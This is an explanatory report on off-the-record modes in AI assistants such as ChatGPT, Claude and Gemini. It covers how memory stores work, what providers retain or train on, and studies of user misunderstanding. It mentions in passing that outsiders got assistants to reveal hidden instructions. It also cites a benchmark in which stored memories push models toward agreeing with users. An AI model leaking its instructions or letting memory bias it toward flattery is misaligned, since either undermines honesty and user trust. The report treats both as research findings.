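# Off-the-record modes in AI assistants with memory

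## What an off-the-record mode has to switch off

Early versions of AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini started every conversation without information from earlier ones. Since 2024, the big assistants have gained persistent memory, which lets them keep information about a user after a conversation ends and use it in later ones. For example, someone who mentions being vegetarian in March gets vegetarian recipes in June.

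People would rather an assistant not remember some conversations. Most assistants now have a setting for this, which ChatGPT and Gemini call temporary chat and Claude calls incognito chat. This report calls all such settings "off-the-record modes", although they don't all exclude the same things. A mode may keep a conversation out of the list of past chats, out of memory, out of the personalization of later replies or out of the training of future models, and users can't tell which from its name. Withholding sensitive details doesn't solve the problem because, as Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) point out in *What should AI forget?*, the assistant often needs those details to give a useful answer. Many people want the assistant to use a fact now and not keep it. How hard that is depends on how many copies of the fact are made and on whether anyone outside the company can check that they are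 gone.

### Where the idea comes from

In journalism, a source who talks off the record does so on the understanding that the reporter will not publish what they hear, though the reporter will remember it. Borisov, Goldberg and Brewer (2004) brought the phrase into computing with a stricter meaning in *Off-the-Record Communication, or, Why Not To Use PGP*. They objected to PGP, a common way to encrypt email, because its users typically keep the same secret keys for years and sign their messages. An eavesdropper who stores the encrypted traffic and later steals the recipient's key can read every old message and prove who wrote it. Their alternative, a protocol for instant messaging, uses short-lived keys and discards them so that nobody can decrypt old messages later. It also replaces signatures with a code computed from a secret that both parties share. The recipient can tell who wrote a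 message but can't prove it to anyone else, since the recipient could have produced the same code. Chow explained these properties in a talk named after the paper, using the example of a reporter and a source who meet in private and can both plausibly deny what they said.

An assistant can't simply adopt that design. The protocol protects two people from everyone else, but in a chat with an assistant, the other party is a company's server. Unless special hardware hides the chat from the company, the server has to read the message to answer it, and the company decides what happens to the record.

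Private browsing is a closer precedent. Apple's Safari had it in 2005, and Google's Chrome introduced its version, Incognito, in 2008. It mostly protects users from other people who use the same computer. A private window leaves no history or cookies on the computer once the user closes it, but websites can still log the visit, and in many cases an employer or internet provider can too.

ChatGPT's first control of this kind worked much the same way. In April 2023 OpenAI let users turn chat history off, which kept new conversations out of the sidebar and out of model training. OpenAI still kept those conversations for 30 days and could review them for abuse before deleting them. ChatGPT had no memory to switch off until February 13, 2024, when OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) announced a test of the feature with a small share of users. The announcement also recommended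 temporary chat for conversations without memory. These chats would not appear in history, use memory or train models.

### How an assistant remembers

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) distinguishes three places where an AI assistant can hold information. The model's weights are the numbers learned in training, and they stay fixed while people use the model. The context is the text the model receives for a single reply. Everything else is in external stores, which are the databases, logs and files that the product around the model maintains.

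What users experience as memory lives in those external stores. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, set out the mechanism in its simplest form. A message arrives, and the system picks out facts that look worth keeping, either at each turn or when the session ends. It saves them as short lines of text, which make up the user's memory:

M = {m₁, m₂, …, mₙ}

When the user opens a new chat and types a question q, the software pastes the saved lines in front of it to build a prompt p, and the model, with weights θ, generates a reply y from that prompt:

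p = [M ‖ q],  y ∼ f(p; θ)

So an old fact can affect a new reply only if training has worked it into θ or software has put it into p.

Outsiders worked out part of this by getting assistants to print their hidden instructions, so the general outline is more certain than the details of any one product. Current products are also more selective than the formula. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT looks for relevant context when that seems likely to improve a reply, and it can draw on past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail.

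Search over past chats uses the transcripts themselves, without first extracting facts from them. When a user asks Claude what they discussed last month, the system searches the old transcripts and brings relevant passages into the current conversation. Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes this as retrieval-augmented generation, and the user sees the search as a step in the chat. Any transcript the search can reach can therefore serve as memory.

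An off-the-record mode also has to switch off background synthesis, in which a process reads many conversations and writes a profile without anyone asking. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, published in June 2026, explains how ChatGPT came to work this way. Its original saved memories were written notes that depended on strong cues, such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore in July, and they went stale. In April 2025 OpenAI added a first version of "dreaming", which learns from the chat history in the background, and in 2026 it rebuilt ChatGPT's memory on top of that process. The system now revises its own notes, so after July it records the planned trip as a past one. Anthropic has moved partly away from background synthesis. Its older system rewrote a summary every 24 hours, while the newer one saves separate topics during the chat.

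Information is harder to remove from a synthesized profile than from a list of saved memories. A user can usually trace a saved memory to the remark that produced it, but a sentence in a profile may draw on hints from five different chats, none of which would look worth deleting.

### One disclosure, followed through

Suppose a payroll manager types, "I'm 46, and twice this month I forgot a meeting I had set up myself. Yesterday I blanked on a colleague's name. Is that normal?" *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026), an audit of ChatGPT data, opens with a similar fictional case. The user gives an age, a job and a cognitive symptom. The visible reply contains no sensitive inference, but the system quietly saves the facts.

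In an ordinary chat, the message goes into the visible history, and so does the reply, which may well repeat the sensitive part. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) defines this spread exactly. A message taints every reply that had it in context, then every reply that had one of those replies in context, and so on. In one example, a user mentions living in Paris to a model that sees only the latest five messages. By the time the model writes the eighth message, the first has dropped out of view, but the answer still reveals the location because an earlier reply carried it forward. Similarly, if the payroll manager deleted only the original question, a later tip about writing down colleagues' names would remain.

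The next store is saved memory, which might hold a line such as "User is 46, works in payroll, has memory lapses." The tentative question has become a flat statement about a person. Zaman and Hoque give real examples of passing symptoms rewritten as ongoing conditions. OpenAI and Anthropic have both said that their assistants avoid saving health details unless asked, so the line might never be written, though Zaman and Hoque found plenty of health information in real ChatGPT memories. If the line is written, it is stored separately from the transcript, and deleting the chat does not delete it in either ChatGPT or the current version of Claude. Deleting only the saved memory can fail too. Ohrimenko removed a fact from the saved memories of Microsoft's Copilot, which replied that it would not retain the fact but then referred to it again, because it was still in the chat history. These single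 demonstrations give no failure rate, but one counterexample is enough to show that clearing one store does not clear the other.

A synthesized profile could go further and connect the lapses with a question about poor sleep from another chat and a request for help answering a complaint from the boss. ChatGPT lets users read a summary of what it has synthesized, but OpenAI warns that the summary may leave things out, so the lapses could be missing from the summary and still be in the profile.

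The provider also keeps its own copies. A deleted ChatGPT chat disappears from the user's view at once, but OpenAI can take up to 30 days to erase it from its systems, according to *How to Delete and Archive Chats in ChatGPT*. OpenAI makes exceptions for legal and security reasons, and for chats it has already separated from the account. It may also keep a log entry for a deleted saved memory for up to 30 days.

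Human reviewers read some chats. In March 2025, Google's page for Gemini users said that it keeps reviewed conversations for up to three years, separately from users' accounts, and that deleting one's activity does not delete them (Google, 2025). The August 2026 version of the page still has an entry on human review (Google, 2026). Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* explains that when a user presses thumbs-down on a reply, the whole conversation is stored for up to five years.

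Automated safety checks also leave records. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* says that if a chat is flagged as a breach of its usage policy, the company may keep the text for two years and the classifier's score for seven. A question about forgotten names should not be flagged. But if the payroll manager added that life no longer seemed worth living, ChatGPT might produce a safety summary, a short factual note that the system can use in later conversations for a limited time. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) limits these notes to rare situations involving suicide, self-harm or harm to others, and treats them as separate from memory and personalization. Turning memory off does not turn them off. There is a decent argument for this, since warning signs may only make sense across several chats, but it is hard for a user who has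 turned memory off to foresee what will still be kept.

Copies can also leave the company. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* warns that GPTs, which are custom versions of ChatGPT, can pass data to outside services. If a GPT sent the symptoms to a clinic finder, the finder's privacy policy would govern that copy, and no setting in ChatGPT could recall it.

Finally, an off-the-record mode has to keep the message out of training data, which it can reach by more than one path. For personal accounts with the relevant setting on, OpenAI may use both chats and remembered information to improve its models, so a saved memory could enter a training set separately from the conversation that produced it. Anthropic may use flagged chats to train models for its safeguards team, which polices misuse. A promise not to use a chat to improve the assistant therefore doesn't rule out training other models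 on it.

### Four promises that sound like one

To clear all these places, a provider must keep four different promises. *Not shown* means the conversation stays out of the user's list of past chats. *Not remembered* means no later reply draws on it, whether through a saved line, a profile or a search. *Not retained* means the provider holds no copy after some stated period. *Not trained on* means no model learns from it, and a careful provider would specify which models. In the notation above, remembering concerns M, training concerns θ, and the other two promises concern copies of q and y that the model may never need again.

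A provider can honour any one of these and still hold the data. Google states that when an organization turns off Gemini's conversation history, new chats don't appear in the activity list but are still saved for up to 72 hours. Someone who turns off ChatGPT's memory keeps all their old chats, and the system may form new memories from them if memory is turned back on. Deleting a Claude conversation can leave behind a memory entry drawn from it. The training switch is independent of the rest, so a user can forbid OpenAI to train on their chats and still have an assistant that remembers what they said.

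Users often don't see these distinctions. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), some participants thought memory was a buffer that exists only within one conversation, while others thought it was an extension of the model's training data. A person who believes the first will open a new chat and assume that nothing carries over from earlier ones. A person who believes the second may turn off the training setting and assume that the assistant has stopped remembering. Lin suggests asking where a particular product stores information and how it reuses it, and distrusting answers about "the AI" in general.

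### Why training is different from storage

A saved memory is an entry in a database. It has an address, so an engineer can find it, delete it and run the same query again to confirm that it is gone. Training leaves nothing of the kind. A model learns from a text x through a small adjustment to its weights, in the simplest version

θ ← θ − η∇ℓ(θ; x)

where ℓ measures how badly the model predicted x and η sets the size of the step. Vast numbers of other texts push the same weights around, and each push depends on where the earlier ones left them. No cell in the model holds the payroll manager's lapses, and no query would return them. A model does sometimes repeat a long and distinctive passage from its training data, which is good evidence that the passage was there. If it repeats nothing, that settles very little. Changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen a text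 is a research problem in its own right, called machine unlearning.

Chatting with a model does not by itself change its weights. The provider has to collect transcripts and train on them later, so deleting a chat before then can still keep it out of training. Under Anthropic's rule, a deleted chat will not enter future training, but it stays in training runs already in progress and in models already trained on it. The promise about training is therefore the one of the four that most needs to hold from the start, and it is also the one users are least able to check afterwards.

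### Reading memory and writing it

"Not remembered" is also ambiguous, because a mode can block reading memory, writing memory, or both. An assistant reads memory when it places M in the prompt of the present chat, and writes memory when it adds something from the present chat to M.

ChatGPT's temporary chat of 2024 blocked both reading from memory and writing to it. Zahn (2026) reported in *ChatGPT: Temporary chat can now use your saved memories* that this changed at the end of August 2026. Users now choose before their first message between a personalized temporary chat, which can read existing memories, and an unpersonalized one, which does not. Neither saves new memories. If the payroll manager uses the personalized kind to prepare for a job interview, nothing from the practice is saved to memory, but the advice may draw on existing memories and include a paragraph on coping with forgetfulness.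 That is convenient for someone who wants personalized help without adding to memory, but unpleasant for someone who thought "temporary" meant the assistant would start fresh, or who has a colleague looking at the screen.

Besides protecting privacy, blocking an assistant from reading memories can keep them from improperly influencing its answers. Pulipaka and colleagues gave 18 models sets of invented memories followed by a question, and had another model score each reply from 1 to 5 for inappropriate influence, counting 3 or more as a failure. The median failure rate was 53% on 200 questions where the memories came from an unrelated part of the user's life. It was 97% on another 200 where the memories contained beliefs or traits that might lead the model to agree with the user. These rates don't represent everyday use, because the team used a search procedure to find cases where models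 fail. But they show that stored facts can affect answers when they shouldn't, and a person asking about memory lapses may want an opinion that isn't influenced by what the assistant already believes about them.

Writing to memory raises a problem of timing. Xu and colleagues compare the controls that assistants offer: a switch for the whole account, deletion of single items after the fact, and the temporary or incognito session. The temporary session comes closest to what people want, but they have to choose it before they start, when they may not know that something private will come up. The payroll manager might open an ordinary chat about a spreadsheet and not mention the lapses until the tenth message, partly to excuse a mistake in the formulas. ChatGPT's locked chats are a partial solution. They can read regular memory, and new messages in them stay out of other chats, but locking a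 chat doesn't affect what ChatGPT already remembered. Users can, however, put a temporary chat on the record at any time by saving it, which makes it a regular chat subject to the account's memory and training settings.

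## What the providers' own documents promise

Companies describe their off-the-record modes in help pages, privacy notices, release notes and messages inside the apps, and a user may need to read several of these to learn what one mode does. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) compares such documents for ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. Christakis, a law professor at University Grenoble Alpes, collected the documents and screenshots between 1 and 23 February 2026 and looked only at adults' text chats on consumer plans. The details with the most practical effect were often missing from the privacy policy and appeared in a help page or a prompt inside the app. Where the documents were vague, Christakis reported that as a finding instead of guessing what they meant.

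The comparison lists an off-the-record mode for every service except DeepSeek. Since then, OpenAI has changed ChatGPT's mode, and Google has added one to AI Mode, the conversational version of Google Search. The table is current as of late 2026, except for the Grok column, which shows what Christakis found in February.

| | ChatGPT temporary chat | Claude incognito chat | Gemini temporary chat | AI Mode temporary thread | Grok private chat |
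|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads existing memory | Only if personalized | No | Unclear | No | Not reported |
| Reads custom instructions | Only if personalized | Yes | Unclear | Not reported | Not reported |
| Adds to memory | No, unless saved | No | No | No | Not reported |
| Appears in history | No, unless saved | No | No | No | No |
| Trains models | No, unless saved | No | No | Not reported | No |
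| Provider's copy | Up to 30 days | 30 days, longer for some employers | 72 hours | Not reported | About 30 days |
| Can the user save it later? | Yes | No | No access after leaving | Disappears on closing | Not reported |
| Tools | Custom GPTs; plugins if personalized | No files or code in the new version; no projects | Unclear | Not reported | Not reported |

The companies largely agree on history, memory and training. They differ more on what the assistant can read during the chat, what happens if the user wants to keep the chat, and how long they retain a copy.

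### What the assistant can still read

According to its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), OpenAI began rolling out a choice between personalized and unpersonalized temporary chats on 27 August 2026. A personalized chat can use memories, custom instructions (standing requests such as "keep answers short") and plugins, which connect ChatGPT to other apps, while an unpersonalized chat can use none of these. Users can't switch partway through, so someone who starts a personalized chat about a job application and then wants to discuss a health problem without ChatGPT's memories affecting the answer has to open a new chat.

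According to the release notes, temporary chats are unpersonalized by default. That seems like the right default, since many people learned what temporary chat did before August and will never read the release notes. But OpenAI's documents are inconsistent. According to its help page, users can turn personalization off before the conversation begins, which suggests that it starts on. *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that temporary chats neither use nor create memories. Since the August change, only the claim about creating memories holds for every temporary chat.

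Claude ignores stored memories in incognito chats, according to Anthropic's *Use incognito chats*, but it can still see the user's personal preferences and custom styles. Those preferences may contain personal facts. If a user once wrote "I'm a nurse with ADHD, so keep it short", Claude can see both facts in an incognito chat. This doesn't carry information out of the chat, but the user may expect "incognito" to mean that Claude starts with no information about them.

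Anthropic also lets users switch memory off for a single chat. Claude then neither uses memory nor adds to it. But the chat stays in the history, and Claude can find it when searching past chats from another conversation, so what the user wrote can still appear in a later reply.

Google recommends temporary chats for information that the user doesn't want Gemini to remember or use for personalization. This promise concerns what Gemini adds to memory. The entries on memory and temporary chats in Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* don't make clear whether Gemini can read existing memories during such a chat.

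Google introduced temporary threads in AI Mode on 17 November 2026. *Temporary threads are now available in AI Mode in Search* (Google, 2026) presents them as a way to keep one's history clean and avoid personalization. *Google AI Mode gets temporary threads for searches you don't want saved* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that a temporary thread doesn't use past preferences, stays out of search history and doesn't affect later personalization. Users can start one by clicking an icon, without changing their other settings.

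Google can use the record of an ordinary search in more ways than it can use a Gemini chat. Google's *Get started with Search Services History & Personalized Recommendations* says that saved history can shape recommendations and ads, depending on the user's settings, and that Google also uses it to train generative AI models. Google says it does not currently use Gemini chats to show ads and will tell users if this changes.

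Keverenge reports that Google describes each temporary thread as completely detached from the user's account. The article connects this phrase only with personalization, so it doesn't establish that Google keeps no copy. It gives no retention period and doesn't mention training. Gemini's temporary chats, which Keverenge describes as essentially the same experience, stay with the user's account for 72 hours.

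### Saving a chat, or losing it

ChatGPT and Claude have opposite policies for users who later decide to keep an off-the-record chat. When a ChatGPT user saves a temporary chat, it becomes a regular one, even if it began without personalization, and any uploaded files may go into the user's library.

Christakis found that OpenAI trains on chats by default on all its consumer plans, free and paid. Unless a user has changed that setting, saving a temporary chat also makes it available for training, which users could easily miss. The help page describes no way to save only part of a conversation, so saving a chat includes whatever the user typed because they expected it to disappear. Someone who wants to keep a single answer would do better to copy it into a document.

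Claude doesn't allow such a conversion. Users can't reopen an incognito chat once they close it, and Anthropic advises them to save anything important first. The University of Michigan's *Delete and start temporary chats in Google Gemini* similarly warns staff and students that they lose access to a temporary chat as soon as they leave it.

Some people will lose their work under Anthropic's rule, but a later click can't undo the exclusion. OpenAI's rule is more convenient, and it would be safer if saving a chat to the history did not also allow training on it. Christakis recommends that, for chats in general, users be able to keep a full history without also accepting training or longer retention.

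ChatGPT's locked chats, which OpenAI introduced on 20 October 2026, let users keep a conversation but hide it. Locked chats don't appear in the regular history or in search, and the user opens them with a four-digit PIN or the device's own unlocking method. Like private browsing, they can hide a conversation from a partner who picks up the phone. The account's retention and training settings still apply, so OpenAI can train on a locked chat if the account allows training.

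### How long the copy stays

OpenAI can keep a temporary chat for up to 30 days for safety reasons. Anthropic keeps incognito chats for 30 days by default, and organizations on its Enterprise plan can set a longer period. Google keeps Gemini's temporary chats for 72 hours. In February 2026, xAI promised to delete Grok's private chats within about 30 days unless it had legal, compliance or safety reasons to keep them.

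Google says it keeps the chats for three days so that Gemini can use the last 24 hours of a chat as context for its replies, so that there is a copy if a system fails, and to protect Google, its users and the public. If Google can do all this in 72 hours, a month looks more like a choice than a technical necessity. OpenAI and Anthropic might reply that some misuse only becomes visible over weeks, which is plausible, but they don't make that argument on their pages about these modes.

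A shorter retention period leaves less for a thief or a court to obtain, although a court can order a company to keep records past its usual limit. For a ChatGPT user, the mode doesn't shorten retention much, because OpenAI can take just as long to erase a regular chat that the user deletes the same day. The mode does keep chats out of memory and training, and the user doesn't have to remember to delete them.

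The short retention periods may not cover every copy. Google's notice allows human reviewers to read temporary chats for safety, though not to improve its AI. The three-year limit for reviewed chats appears in a passage that covers safety reviews and makes no exception for temporary chats. It is therefore unclear whether Google deletes a reviewed temporary chat after 72 hours or may keep it for up to three years.

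Claude's documents leave a similar question open. The incognito page doesn't say whether Anthropic's two-year limit for flagged chats applies. Most users will never write anything that gets flagged, but automated checks make mistakes, and someone who chose incognito to discuss a sensitive subject, such as drug use or self-harm, is probably more likely than average to be flagged.

### Feedback and safety exceptions

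A user who has opted out of training can accidentally allow it for one conversation by rating a reply. OpenAI warns that it may train on the entire conversation if such a user presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Christakis found the same rule at xAI, which explained it on a help page rather than beside the opt-out switch.

Christakis counts "at least two" providers with this override, and Google is arguably a third. If a Gemini user has switched off Keep activity, the setting that saves chats to their account, and then sends feedback, Google collects the last 24 hours of their chats, including any files and connected-app data in them. Specially trained teams review the material. Google can use it to develop its machine-learning technologies and may keep reviewed material, disconnected from the account, for up to three years. Unlike OpenAI's rule, Google's can cover conversations that the user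 never rated.

Companies have a reason to collect some context with a rating, because an engineer can't do much with a thumbs-down on a reply they can't see. That reason supports using the conversation to investigate the complaint, but it gives less support to training on the conversation and very little to taking other chats from the same day. Christakis recommends that a rating not override an opt-out or, failing that, that the company show an unavoidable notice first.

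OpenAI, xAI and Google describe these rules for people who have changed an account setting. It is less clear what a rating does inside an off-the-record chat. OpenAI promises not to train on a temporary chat while it remains temporary, and attaches no condition about feedback. Google also promises not to train on temporary chats, without a condition about feedback, but lists processing feedback among its reasons for keeping them. Anthropic's incognito page doesn't mention ratings, so it is unclear whether the company's five-year storage of rated chats applies to incognito chats. Until the companies clarify this, the cautious choice is not to rate replies in these chats.

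Safety features create another exception, which in ChatGPT concerns the use of earlier conversations. According to OpenAI's help page, the safety features that stay on when memory is off also work in temporary chats. A person who mentioned suicide last week and opens an unpersonalized temporary chat today may therefore get a reply that takes the earlier conversation into account. The page doesn't say whether information from a temporary chat can also carry over into a later conversation, which matters more to someone deciding whether to confide in the mode.

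None of these modes entirely rules out human review. Christakis found that all five companies reserve the right to have people read conversations and rarely specify when someone will read a particular chat. Google was the most direct, with a bold warning not to enter confidential information that the user wouldn't want a reviewer to see. People at Google may read temporary chats for fewer purposes than ordinary ones. Christakis thinks users with very sensitive questions need stricter limits on staff access, and proposes a separate "Sealed Mode" to provide them.

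### Employers and outside services

On a work account, an employer can have access to an off-the-record chat that doesn't appear in the employee's history. Anthropic includes incognito chats in the data exports that account owners on Team and Enterprise plans can obtain. Enterprise customers can also retrieve them through its Compliance API, which lets an organization's software collect employees' chats. OpenAI gives eligible Enterprise customers the same kind of access to temporary chats for 30 days, even if the organization has set a different retention period for its other chats.

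Suppose the payroll manager uses an incognito chat on the company's Claude account to ask about memory lapses. The chat never appears in the sidebar, Claude won't bring it up again, and Anthropic won't train on it, but the employer can still export it. This seems the most likely of the documented exceptions to hurt someone, because the person reading the chat would have power over the user's job. Employers may have good reasons to keep records of work, and Anthropic states the rule on its help page, but an employee who opens an incognito chat may not have read that page.

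Outside services are a bigger problem when the mode can do more. In the new version of Claude, incognito chats can't create files or run code, and users can't start one inside a project. ChatGPT's temporary chats work with custom GPTs and, if personalized, with plugins, which makes them more useful but means more services can receive the data. OpenAI warns that a service that receives data from a custom GPT may keep it for longer than 30 days and use it for other purposes.

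OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it plans to retire custom GPTs and move their users to plugins. The warning on the temporary chat page is about custom GPTs, but a plugin that sends a query to an outside company raises the same issue. An unpersonalized chat is the best choice for a user who wants the fewest copies, because it can't use plugins.

### Opting out later

Turning training off for the whole account has much the same effect on training as using these modes, if the user does so on the first day and never rates a reply. But someone who opts out after a year of chatting may leave that year's conversations unprotected. OpenAI applies an opt-out only to new conversations, and, as Christakis points out, no opt-out can reliably take back what a model has already learned. An off-the-record chat avoids this problem because the exclusion applies from the first message.

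New terms can also apply to old chats. After Anthropic changed its terms in 2025, an old conversation became subject to the user's current training setting if the user accepted the new terms and then reopened the conversation. This can't happen to an incognito chat, because users can't reopen it.

Google's notice states that Gemini's settings don't control whether Google processes chats to create anonymized data for improving its services. That passage doesn't mention temporary chats. Anonymized data carries less risk than a transcript with a name on it, but a user who thinks they have refused all use of their chats for product improvement is mistaken.

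### What happens without the mode

The benefit of an off-the-record mode depends on what the company does with ordinary chats. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King and colleagues (2025) examined the privacy policies of six American developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to Christakis's account of their results, all six trained on users' chats by default, and some kept the data indefinitely. The opt-outs varied in clarity and effectiveness. Business customers' data was usually excluded from training unless they opted in.

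King and colleagues also objected to the label on OpenAI's training switch, "Improve the model for everyone". They argued that it appeals to users' guilt by presenting the use of their data as a favour to other people. A label such as "Train on my chats" would be plainer.

Christakis reached a similar conclusion about defaults from a partly different group of companies. King and colleagues included Microsoft's Copilot and Meta AI, which Christakis left out because they belong to larger platforms with their own data flows. Christakis added Grok and DeepSeek. The agreement is reassuring, but the studies are not fully independent, since both cover Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and rely on the same kind of document. Christakis also concludes that every major provider trains by default, which slightly overstates the entry for DeepSeek, whose policy permits training without making the default clear.

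Until September 2025, Anthropic didn't train on consumer chats unless users sent feedback, and many people who cared about privacy chose Claude partly for that reason. Anthropic then made training the default. Existing users saw the training setting on a screen where they had to accept new terms. Anthropic may keep users' data for up to five years if training is on and 30 days if it is off, although deleting a chat overrides the five-year period. The new default made incognito chats more useful, because Anthropic excludes them from training whatever the account setting.

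Users also need these modes for different reasons at different companies. A ChatGPT user can turn training off and still keep their past chats, which Christakis treats as a benchmark for the industry, so they need temporary chat mainly to keep a conversation out of memory and history. Google's Keep activity setting controls history and training together, so a Gemini user who wants to return to old conversations has to let Google train on them. Temporary chats let that user exclude a few sensitive conversations and keep the rest, but they don't help with a sensitive conversation the user wants to return to, such as one about a long illness.

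An off-the-record mode may also exclude advertising. In February 2026 OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT with adults in the United States on its Free plan and its cheaper paid plan, Go. By default OpenAI could choose ads using past chats and memories as well as the current conversation, but it showed no ads in temporary chats. Since then it has allowed temporary chats to read memories. Saving a temporary chat turns it into a regular chat, so a user on those plans has reason to check the ad settings before saving anything private.

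### What documents can't show

Christakis states that the study doesn't audit how companies handle data inside their systems. A privacy notice is good evidence of what a company has committed to and what it has reserved the right to do, but weak evidence of what it does. OpenAI writes that it "may" keep a copy of a temporary chat for up to 30 days, so it could be keeping every chat for the full period or deleting most of them within hours. Google reserves the right to have people read temporary chats, but that doesn't show how often it happens. A help page also wouldn't reveal a fault that sent incognito chats into a training set.

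Asking the assistant doesn't help either. On 23 February 2026 Christakis asked all five chatbots how likely it was that unpublished academic ideas from a chat would reach other users. Each called the risk very low, extremely low or negligible, then recommended precautions, including private chat modes, opting out of training, and keeping distinctive terms out of the conversation. Christakis doesn't treat the answers as evidence about the companies' practices, since language models make things up, including about themselves. The test is still a useful record of what a worried user would hear.

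Users can check some of the promises themselves. They can confirm that a conversation is missing from the list of past chats. They can also open a new chat and ask about the subject to see whether the assistant remembers it, though a failure to remember proves little, because the system may bring up a stored fact only when it seems relevant. Users have no comparable way to check retention or training, since they would see no difference on screen if, for example, OpenAI kept a copy of a temporary chat past 30 days.

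## What users expect and what they want kept out

An off-the-record mode only helps people who know roughly what it covers and think to use it in time. Years before assistants had memory, researchers found that most people knew private browsing keeps visits out of the browser's history, but many also expected it to hide them from websites, employers and Google.

### The misunderstanding in browsers

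In *Your Secrets Are Safe*, Wu, Gupta and colleagues (2018) studied the short explanation browsers show when someone opens a private window. They recruited 460 American adults through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked them to imagine a new browser called Onyx. Each person read one of 13 explanations. Twelve came from real browsers, with only the name changed, and the thirteenth was a control that promised privacy and safety without details. Participants then predicted what would happen in 20 situations, such as whether items left in a shopping cart in a private window would still be there later.

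Nearly everyone understood a few of the effects on the user's own computer. For example, 94.8% knew that a private window leaves nothing in the browser's history menu. Other local effects confused people, and 51.7% were wrong about whether the browser would keep its list of downloaded files. Many also expected protection beyond the computer. Of all participants, 56.3% thought that Google would not save a user's searches while they were logged in to a Google account. Another 40.2% thought websites could not estimate the user's location, 37.0% thought an employer could not track browsing on its own network, and 27.1% expected better protection against viruses.

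The mistake about Google matters most for assistants. Most people who made it reasoned that private mode doesn't save search history, so they were confusing the browser's history with Google's own records. This is even easier to do with an assistant, because the same company runs both the list of past chats and the servers that hold its own copies. A user who doesn't see a temporary chat in the list might conclude that the company no longer has it.

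Better explanations helped only slightly. The team scored people on the 14 situations where the right answer didn't depend on the browser or the context. Those who read the control text got 10.4 right on average. The new and old versions of Chrome's desktop text raised the average to 11.1 and 11.3 respectively, and no other text made a statistically significant difference. Both Chrome texts included a warning that websites, employers and internet providers might still see the user's activity, but so did Brave's, so the warning may not explain the result. The evidence for Chrome's texts is also fairly weak, because the p-values were about 0.03 and the team compared twelve texts with the control. It is more certain that none of the texts helped much, even though people had just read them and could reopen them while answering.

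Abu-Salma and Livshits reviewed browsers' interfaces and then studied users. They found that most participants misunderstood how private browsing works, and that this affected how they used it.

Habib, Colnago and colleagues (2018), in *Away From Prying Eyes*, studied what people do in private windows, using browsing records from 451 volunteers who let researchers monitor their home computers between October 2014 and December 2017. Only 184 of the volunteers used private browsing, and it appeared in 4% of 167,128 browsing sessions. People logged in to a service in 38% of the 6,327 private sessions, ran a search in 33% and visited adult sites in 24%.

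The team also surveyed 227 people from the monitored panel and 305 from Mechanical Turk. Participants mainly wanted to hide their activity from others who used the same computer, which private browsing does well. But 39% of each group thought private browsing let them browse anonymously. Among those who shopped in private windows, between a fifth and a quarter thought it protected their credit card or other private information.

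Habib and colleagues compared survey answers with computer records for 21 people over the same 30 days. On average across nine activities, only 40% of the people who reported doing something in private mode had done it on the monitored computer. Some of the others had probably used a phone or another computer. Embarrassment seems to have affected the answers less than one might expect, since all nine people whose records included private visits to adult sites also reported them. The group was small, but the comparison is a reason to trust surveys more on why people use a mode than on how often they use it. Most research on assistants relies only on people's own accounts.

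### What people think an assistant remembers

For *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues interviewed 18 people in China, aged 19 to 27, mainly about ChatGPT's memory. The participants fell into four groups. One group thought memory lasts for one conversation, and another thought it adds to the training data. A third described a process that selects and summarizes what users say. One software engineer guessed that the system extracts the points it needs and stores them separately, which is close to how saved memories work. The fourth group, which included an AI researcher who had never used the feature, said they didn't know how it works.

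People who believe that memory ends with the conversation may start a new chat to keep earlier topics out of it. In *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), an interview study of people who use AI companions, one participant deliberately started a new conversation so that a personal issue would not carry over into a new task. With memory on, a new chat doesn't keep anything out, so some people who start one probably think they are off the record when they are not.

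People may also not know that an off-the-record mode exists. One of the 18 interviewees wished for a "browser-like incognito window" that would switch memory off for a while. ChatGPT's temporary chat already did this. Another interviewee had turned memory on and never opened the page for managing it.

Others understood the controls but doubted they worked. The engineer who described memory so well could delete an entry in the app, but was sceptical that OpenAI would delete it from its database. In *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations* (2026), a companion user was sure the provider keeps its own copy. These doubts are partly justified, since the providers' documents allow them to keep copies of entries for a time after a user deletes them. The doubts also make the controls less useful, because someone who expects deletion to fail has little reason to try it.

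Participants in that study told their companions more over time, and the companion's memory was part of why they felt close to it. One participant was more careful with ChatGPT, which felt more like a clever machine than a confidant. Turning memory off altogether would therefore take away what some of these users value most. They need a way to exclude particular conversations from memory.

Some people use temporary chats to keep their conversations private from people around them. Song, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Look, But I Know You Do*, studied people who share an AI account with others, such as siblings. Participants thought it was wrong to read each other's chats, but many did it anyway. To keep their own chats from being read, they avoided sensitive subjects, deleted or edited their history, used temporary chats, or opened a separate free account for a few private questions.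 The promise that matters most to these people is that the chat won't appear in the chat list, which they can check themselves. They also need it to stay out of memory, since the assistant might otherwise mention it to a sibling.

These interviews are evidence that the beliefs exist, but they can't be used to estimate how common each one is. Zhang and colleagues' sample was mostly young and highly educated, and companion users have unusual reasons to care about memory. Given the education level of Zhang and colleagues' sample, the mistakes are unlikely to be limited to people with little education.

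### What people wanted an assistant to forget

Xu and colleagues asked people what they had told an assistant and later wished it would forget. They recruited American adults through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and accepted only those who had used an assistant for at least a month and had wanted it to forget something. Each person described one to three real incidents, without repeating the sensitive details. The questions covered what the person had expected, when they had changed their mind and what they did about it. The final set contained 179 incidents from 146 people.

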